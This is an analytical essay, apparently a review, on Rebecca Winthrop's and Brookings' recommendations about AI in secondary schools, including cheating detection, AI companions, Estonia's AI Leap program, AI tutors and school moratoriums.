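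Distrust can do damage even when it affects less than half a school. Teachers use homework to find out what the class hasn't understood, and they can't do this if they don't know who wrote it. They also spend time policing AI use. In Dwyer and Laird's survey, 68% of teachers regularly used software to detect AI writing, but only 28% had received guidance on what to do if they suspected a student. Winthrop points out that such software wrongly flags students' work, particularly that of neurodivergent and multilingual students. In the survey, 40% of teachers agreed that a student had gotten in trouble for how they reacted when an adult confronted them, so a student who is justifiably angry at a false accusation can end up in more trouble for showing it.

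Banning AI may not restore trust. At schools with a ban, 69% of teachers were distrustful, compared with 48% at schools that allowed AI. Bans may encourage suspicion, but schools may also have introduced them because they had more cheating. Teachers at schools with bans were more likely to report that students had used AI to write and submit a paper.

### AI companions and criticism

Winthrop fears that AI companions will leave teenagers less able to take criticism, and many teenagers already use them. Burns and colleagues cite a Common Sense Media finding that one in three US teens like talking to an AI friend at least as much as talking to a person. WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* reports that 42% of students said they or someone they knew had used AI for companionship. The 42% figure is hard to interpret because several students may be reporting the same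 user.

Winthrop's argument also requires that habits from these conversations carry over into class, and she offers no study showing that they do. Children already deal with indulgent grandparents and strict coaches, and most learn to expect different things from them. Adults can also give too much praise, and Anderson and Winthrop blame endless praise from adults for making students in achiever mode afraid to take risks. An AI companion might make this worse, especially for a lonely child who hears few other opinions. Researchers could test this by having some teenagers give up companions for a few months, then comparing how they and those who kept using them revise an essay after tough comments.

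### Changing the assignments

The task force's first recommendation is to change what students do in school, and Winthrop sorts the changes in teaching into three kinds. One is AI-aware assignments, which AI can't easily complete. She advises teachers to show an assignment to a few students beforehand, ask how they would get around it, and replace it if AI can do it.

In AI-assisted teaching, students use AI for a specific learning goal. At a public charter middle school in Hawaii, students measure sea levels outdoors and then use an AI application to analyze their data in more depth than they otherwise could.

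AI-resistant teaching sets aside time for students to work without AI. Winthrop also recommends in-class exams and oral presentations, which let a teacher see what students can do unaided. These would help the freshman who got a C, because her classmates couldn't use a chatbot during the exam.

These methods have drawbacks. A teacher with 125 students would need almost 21 hours to give each one a ten-minute oral exam. An in-class essay shows what a student can do in an hour, but it can't replace the experience of working on an argument for a week. Teachers will also have to keep replacing AI-aware assignments as chatbots improve.

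Winthrop favors applied projects as a way to make students curious, which more exams won't do. Students might learn the Pythagorean theorem because a project requires it, teach it to a teammate and practice it in different contexts. She would assess whether they can use what they know, for example by applying physics to repair a broken motor. But students can also ask AI to plan a project and write it up, so teachers would have to see much of the work as it happens, which takes class time.

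When Allison asked how much time students should spend in explorer mode, Winthrop said she would love to see 50–60% in middle and high school. She had never thought about it as a percentage, so the figure is a hope, not a research finding. She also thinks it unfair to leave these changes to teachers, who now bear the burden. Penuel criticizes the task force for not making clear who should carry out its recommendations. A teacher can rewrite an assignment alone, but she can't change the timetable or what colleges look for.

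### Redesigning California's secondary schools

Brookings' *Redesigning California's education systems for an AI world* (November 2026) extends the case for change to a whole state. It proposes four moves and calls the redesign of secondary schools "essential" to preparing students for a world with AI. Winthrop's center scheduled a public discussion for December 1 on lessons from California.

*High School as a Launch Point* (Kurlaender et al., 2026) independently supports the view that California's high schools need to improve. It finds that they don't yet provide consistent opportunities for students' wider development. But the need for change isn't evidence that a particular redesign will work.

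Some of the evidence on applied learning is encouraging. *Building on What Works*, from the California education research center PACE, reports better educational outcomes among Los Angeles students who complete career pathways that are well integrated with their other studies. However, students who complete a demanding program may have been more motivated to begin with, so the pathways may not explain all of the difference.

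In her Senate testimony, Winthrop cites an evaluation of California's community schools, in which chronic absenteeism fell by 30% and achievement rose compared with a control group. But community schools also bring in health care and social services, and a student who gets treatment for asthma may attend more often whatever her lessons are like.

Reeve's trials are the strongest evidence that Winthrop cites. When teachers offered manageable choices, explained the reasons for assignments and asked students what they were curious about, achievement, motivation and behavior improved. Teachers can make these small changes in ordinary lessons under an existing curriculum, so the trials are a good reason to train teachers now but a much weaker one to rebuild the school day around explorer mode.

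None of this research shows that students in redesigned schools hand less of their work to AI. California could test this by introducing the changes in stages and choosing the first schools by lottery. Researchers could then compare those schools with the ones still waiting by giving students in both groups supervised tests and asking how they use AI.

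## Narrow and wide AI use, and the policies she supports

Rebuilding secondary schools would take years, but schools have to decide now which AI their students may use. Winthrop bases her advice on a distinction between narrow and wide AI use. In Brookings' *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* (2026), she describes narrow AI as applications built on vetted content and embedded in high-quality teaching. Wide use means young people spending a lot of time with general-purpose chatbots, which weren't designed mainly for education or child development.

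Winthrop credits the terms to Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of how technology companies treat their users. AI researchers have long used "narrow AI" to mean a system that can do only one kind of task, such as playing chess, but a narrow tool in Winthrop's sense can run on the same model as ChatGPT.

### What the distinction combines

Narrow use often combines several features: the tool has an educational purpose, someone has checked its content, and a teacher supervises. In many of the examples Winthrop likes best, the user is also an adult. Three cases show that a use can have some of these features without the others.

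| Case | Purpose of the tool | Content | Supervision | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor gets suggestions from AI during a lesson | Teaching | The tutor can check it | The tutor is present | Adult |
| A chatbot in a digital textbook explains a passage another way | Teaching | Tied to the textbook | Often none at home | Student |
| A student asks ChatGPT to quiz her on her class notes | General | Nobody checks it | None | Student |

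The tutor's use of AI is narrow in every respect. She can ignore a bad suggestion, and the child still learns from a person. Winthrop says such tools can especially help less experienced tutors.

But adults' use of AI isn't always safe for students. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes one of the first randomized trials of AI in teaching, which found that AI can undermine learning. Students found AI-assisted classes less interesting, enjoyable and important. According to Barshay, the harm was greatest among weaker instructors, the opposite of what one would expect from the tutoring example. Pedro (2026), in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, discusses a University of Pennsylvania experiment, probably the same one, and concludes that benefits for teachers don't automatically reach students. Perhaps a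 teacher who takes a finished lesson from a chatbot skips the planning in which she would have noticed where the class would get stuck.

The textbook is narrow in purpose and content, but a student can use it alone. The student might ask for an explanation after struggling with a paragraph, or ask for one every time without struggling first.

The quiz looks like wide use by Winthrop's definition. Yet Brookings' *Recommendations to mitigate risks and harness the benefits of generative AI* (2026), a brief drawn from the task force's report, lists personalized quizzes among students' "creative applications" of AI. The approval makes sense because the student still has to remember the answers. The main risk to her is that the chatbot will mark a right answer wrong. If she asked the same chatbot, under the same supervision, to write her essay, the effect on her learning could be very different.

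It is therefore better to judge AI use by whether the student still does the thinking that an assignment is meant to practice than by the kind of tool. Winthrop's definition is also weak because, if narrow use must take place within high-quality teaching, it is almost true by definition that narrow use helps. A defender could explain away any tool that failed by blaming the teaching around it. To test the claim, researchers would have to classify a tool as narrow before they knew its results.

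### Smaller models

Winthrop told Allison that she has changed her mind about how powerful an AI model schools need. Rewriting a fourth-grade text for second or third graders doesn't take "the collective power of the Internet," so she is interested in small language models and in models that run on a school's own computers. These models use less energy, which matters to the many students who are angry about AI's effect on the climate.

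A model on a school computer could also keep students' data at the school. But a model's size has little to do with whether students learn. The Turkish experiment used the same model for the chatbot that harmed learning and the one that mostly did not, and even a small model can write a passable book report. Winthrop also considers anything that draws on the whole internet unsafe for children, and most small models were trained on web text too.

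Winthrop worries that poorer schools will get less accurate AI because the best models cost more. Small models could also be less accurate, so they would suit tasks where a teacher can check the result, such as simplifying a reading passage, better than tutoring a student who can't spot mistakes.

### Estonia's AI Leap

Winthrop's largest example of a narrow tool is AI Leap, a national program that Estonia launched in 2025. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, its pilot year covered 154 upper secondary schools, with about 4,900 teachers and 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11. (Winthrop gives the grades as 11 and 12.) Teachers got premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, along with training. From late January 2026, students got a learning app based on ChatGPT. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether she is short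 on time. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for how the app should behave, such as asking students to explain their reasoning.

In her September Brookings commentary, Winthrop sees more good news for teachers than for students in the program's first year. Teachers said they saved an average of 1.8 hours a week, and 44% said the tool helped them shift from delivering knowledge to facilitating critical thinking. But 73.4% agreed that students could produce high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it. Among students, the app had a net promoter score of −27.5 on a scale from −100 to 100. This score is the percentage of users who would eagerly recommend a product minus the percentage who wouldn't.

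These figures come from surveys without a control group. Such surveys can show what teachers and students think and, if repeated, whether their views change, but they can't show what would have happened without the program. Slides by the director of AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian) report that the share of teachers who had changed homework because of AI rose from 66% in the autumn to 71% in the spring (TI-Hüpe, 2026), but it might have risen anyway as AI spread. The time savings are also estimates, which 723 teachers made about their own work, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on education.

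Winthrop presents the 73.4% figure as a sign that even well-designed narrow tools can have unintended consequences, but the evidence for this is weak. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) reports that 90% of Estonian upper secondary students had already used AI for learning by early 2024. When students got the app two years later, many ignored it. In May 2026, TI-Hüpe counted 19,674 invited students, of whom 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705 used the app in a month. Much of the work that students couldn't explain probably came from ordinary chatbots, in which case the figure is evidence about wide AI use.

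The −27.5 score comes from 182 students, fewer than 1% of those with access. Their average satisfaction was 3.07 out of 5, against a target of 4.2. Some complained that the app asked too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT was better, while others liked that the app didn't give answers away. Winthrop writes that the score would be a red flag for any technology company. It would, but students can learn from a tutor even if they're annoyed that it won't write their essays. The complaints fit Winthrop's prediction that students won't choose a study mode when a chatbot that gives answers is available. They don't show whether the students who used the app learned more.

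A randomized trial that the University of Tartu is running with Stanford University and OpenAI should help answer that. It involves more than 9,000 students, and the program plans to publish interim results during the 2026/27 school year. OpenAI is a partner in the trial and supplies the app, even though, as Park notes, its own report advises governments to commission independent evaluations that suppliers can't veto.

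Estonia is expanding AI Leap before the results are in. Eurydice, the European education information network, reported in November 2026 that the expansion covered general and vocational education. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has assessed the program at the request of the foundation that runs it. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* lists the 12 potential risks it identified, including less reliable assessment and weaker relationships between teachers and students. Winthrop is also concerned about those relationships, because many Estonian students reported asking AI before they asked a teacher. Jezierski reports in *Students expect clear rules for using AI* that about a third of high school students turn to AI first.

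### AI tutors

An educational purpose alone doesn't make an AI tutor effective. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports on a study in which an AI tutor did worse than human teachers and struggled to give good feedback. The British government plans to introduce such tutors for disadvantaged students, but the researchers called the evidence base for them "lacking."

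The value of an AI tutor also depends on what it would replace. The study is a reason not to replace teachers, but a child with no other tutor might still benefit. In *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, Burns (2026) argues for using AI alongside human tutors.

Winthrop's distinction implies that an AI tutor should work better when a teacher supervises its use. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning classes to two groups, giving both the same tutor, and having teachers supervise its use in only one group.

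### The 12 recommendations

The task force's advice covers much more than the choice of tools. It groups 12 recommendations under three pillars.

| Pillar | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Prosper | Change what students do in school; design tools with teachers, students and families; use AI that teaches instead of telling; research children's learning and development |
| Prepare | Teach AI literacy; train teachers; set out a clear vision for ethical use; find new ways to pay for equal access |
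| Protect | Design platforms for children's mental health instead of addictive engagement; regulate educational AI; buy technology that protects students; help families manage AI at home |

The Estonian app is an attempt to build AI that teaches students instead of telling them the answer. Winthrop cites the Netherlands as an example of designing tools with teachers, who identify a problem and then work on it with researchers and technologists. One project is an early warning system for primary school children who may struggle with handwriting.

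Companies have less reason to follow the advice on engagement, because a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to see her friends gets used less. Schools can put some pressure on companies by choosing which products to buy. Utah audited its schools' educational technology and found that half of the tools didn't comply with student data privacy agreements. Los Angeles was about to introduce an AI assistant but dropped it after the supplier went bankrupt and a whistleblower raised concerns about student data.

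The procurement recommendation covers privacy, safety and security, but a product could meet all three requirements and teach nothing, so schools also need evidence about learning. *New Project Identifies Strengths and Weaknesses of a Collection of AI Learning* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a review that found strengths in some of these products and a risk that others could hurt achievement.

The task force's definition of AI literacy includes understanding how AI works and how it affects people, as well as knowing how to use it. The Brookings brief suggests that students who build a machine learning model could also examine how biased data harms communities. Much of AI literacy can be taught without a chatbot, so a school could still teach it while restricting students' chatbot use.

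Penuel complained that the report leaves it unclear who should act. The same brief, which Brookings published in March 2026, the month his review came out, partly answers this. A chart assigns leading and supporting roles to eight groups, including governments, technology companies, families and students. But all eight have a role in the first recommendation, and the brief encourages everyone to pick at least one recommendation and take concrete steps. A school principal with a small budget would still not know what to do first. Penuel also argued, in the National Education Policy Center summary, that decision makers get little guidance on how to evaluate or carry out the proposals, and that criticism therefore still has force.

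### Age limits and moratoriums

Winthrop's own positions became firmer during 2026. She told Allison that "we have to shut down wide AI use in K-12," and summed up the policy as "do not let kids under 18 access AI friends, chatbots, and companions." She presents this as the upshot of the task force's report, but its 12 recommendations call more generally for regulation and safer design.

Read literally, her rule would forbid the personalized quiz approved in the brief, and perhaps the chatbot in the textbook, but she presumably means general-purpose chatbots. Even so, the case for keeping children away from AI companions is stronger than the case for keeping a 17-year-old away from ChatGPT, because children have little need of companions for schoolwork. According to Fintech Baltic, the European Parliament passed a narrower resolution, which calls for an age limit of 16 for social media without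 parental consent and the same limit for AI companions that pose risks to minors.

Winthrop also supports the limits that Utah set by law in spring 2026 and the year-long moratoriums on student AI use that New York City and Los Angeles adopted around the start of September. Utah and New York City still let teachers use AI for many professional purposes. Both exempt computer science, career and technical education, assistive technology for students with learning differences, and support for multilingual learners. These exemptions protect several of the benefits the task force found.

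Part of her case is political. New York's draft guidance on AI drew about 6,500 public comments, and she argues that schools can't introduce AI successfully against parents' wishes. She also cites a finding that 83% of parents believe children need to learn to think critically without relying on AI. Parents could believe that and still want their children to use an AI tutor, so the figure doesn't measure support for a moratorium.

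Critics argue that restrictions will stifle innovation, block good uses along with bad ones, and leave students unprepared for a world full of AI. Winthrop replies that not all innovation is good, that exemptions can allow the good uses, and that students must learn to think before they use AI tools to replace or assist their thinking.

Her last point is convincing for an eight-year-old learning to write paragraphs, but less so for a high school senior who writes well and will start a job in June. Winthrop doesn't say how a school would know a student is ready. Still, one year without AI in class is unlikely to leave anyone unprepared, since chatbots are easy to use and today's techniques may soon be out of date. A longer ban would be harder to defend. It could also hinder the research the task force wants, because schools can't test narrow tools on students who aren't allowed to use them,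 unless research is exempt too.

### Student AI councils

Winthrop wants students to help make these decisions, and she recommends that every school set up a student AI council with real influence (Winthrop, 2026; *Enhancing student agency through school AI councils*; interview with Allison). Members would test products before the school bought them, tell teachers which assignments worked, and review contracts that hand over students' data.

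The students Winthrop meets are increasingly negative about AI. She cites a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, in which the share of Gen Z respondents who felt excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% in a year, while the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. Jezierski writes that students in Estonia expect to draw up agreements with their teachers on when and how they may use AI.

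A council could tell a school things that adults don't know, such as which assignments everyone gives to ChatGPT. But engaged students are probably the most likely to volunteer. A school would have to recruit some who are coasting, or it would repeat the mistake of designing for motivated students, which Winthrop attributes to technology companies.

### AI use outside school

Winthrop says that much wide use happens at home and that AI in school is more often built around a particular lesson. A school moratorium could therefore stop some of the use she considers beneficial without affecting much of the harmful use. The exemptions reduce the loss of beneficial use but do nothing about harmful use outside school.

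Estonia's leaders decided that a ban wasn't credible because so many students already used AI, and offered them a better tool instead. But fewer than a third of the invited students used it in a given month, so that approach hasn't solved the problem either.

Guidance from teachers may reach further, affecting how students use AI at home. Park reports on a survey of 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries by ThinkYoung, a think tank. Among students without teacher guidance, 36% had AI do their assignments, compared with 18% of those with guidance. The survey can't show that guidance caused the difference, since teachers who give it may also set more interesting work. But if guidance accounts for even part of the gap, a moratorium that discourages teachers from discussing AI would be a mistake.

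An age limit would also apply at home, because companies would have to enforce it. Winthrop knows that asking for a birth date won't be enough. Stricter checks may require users, including adults, to hand over an identity document or a face scan, which would conflict with the task force's concern for children's privacy.

The moratoriums could still help with homework if schools use the year to change it. A student who let ChatGPT write her essay at home would have more reason to write it herself if she had to defend it in class the next day.
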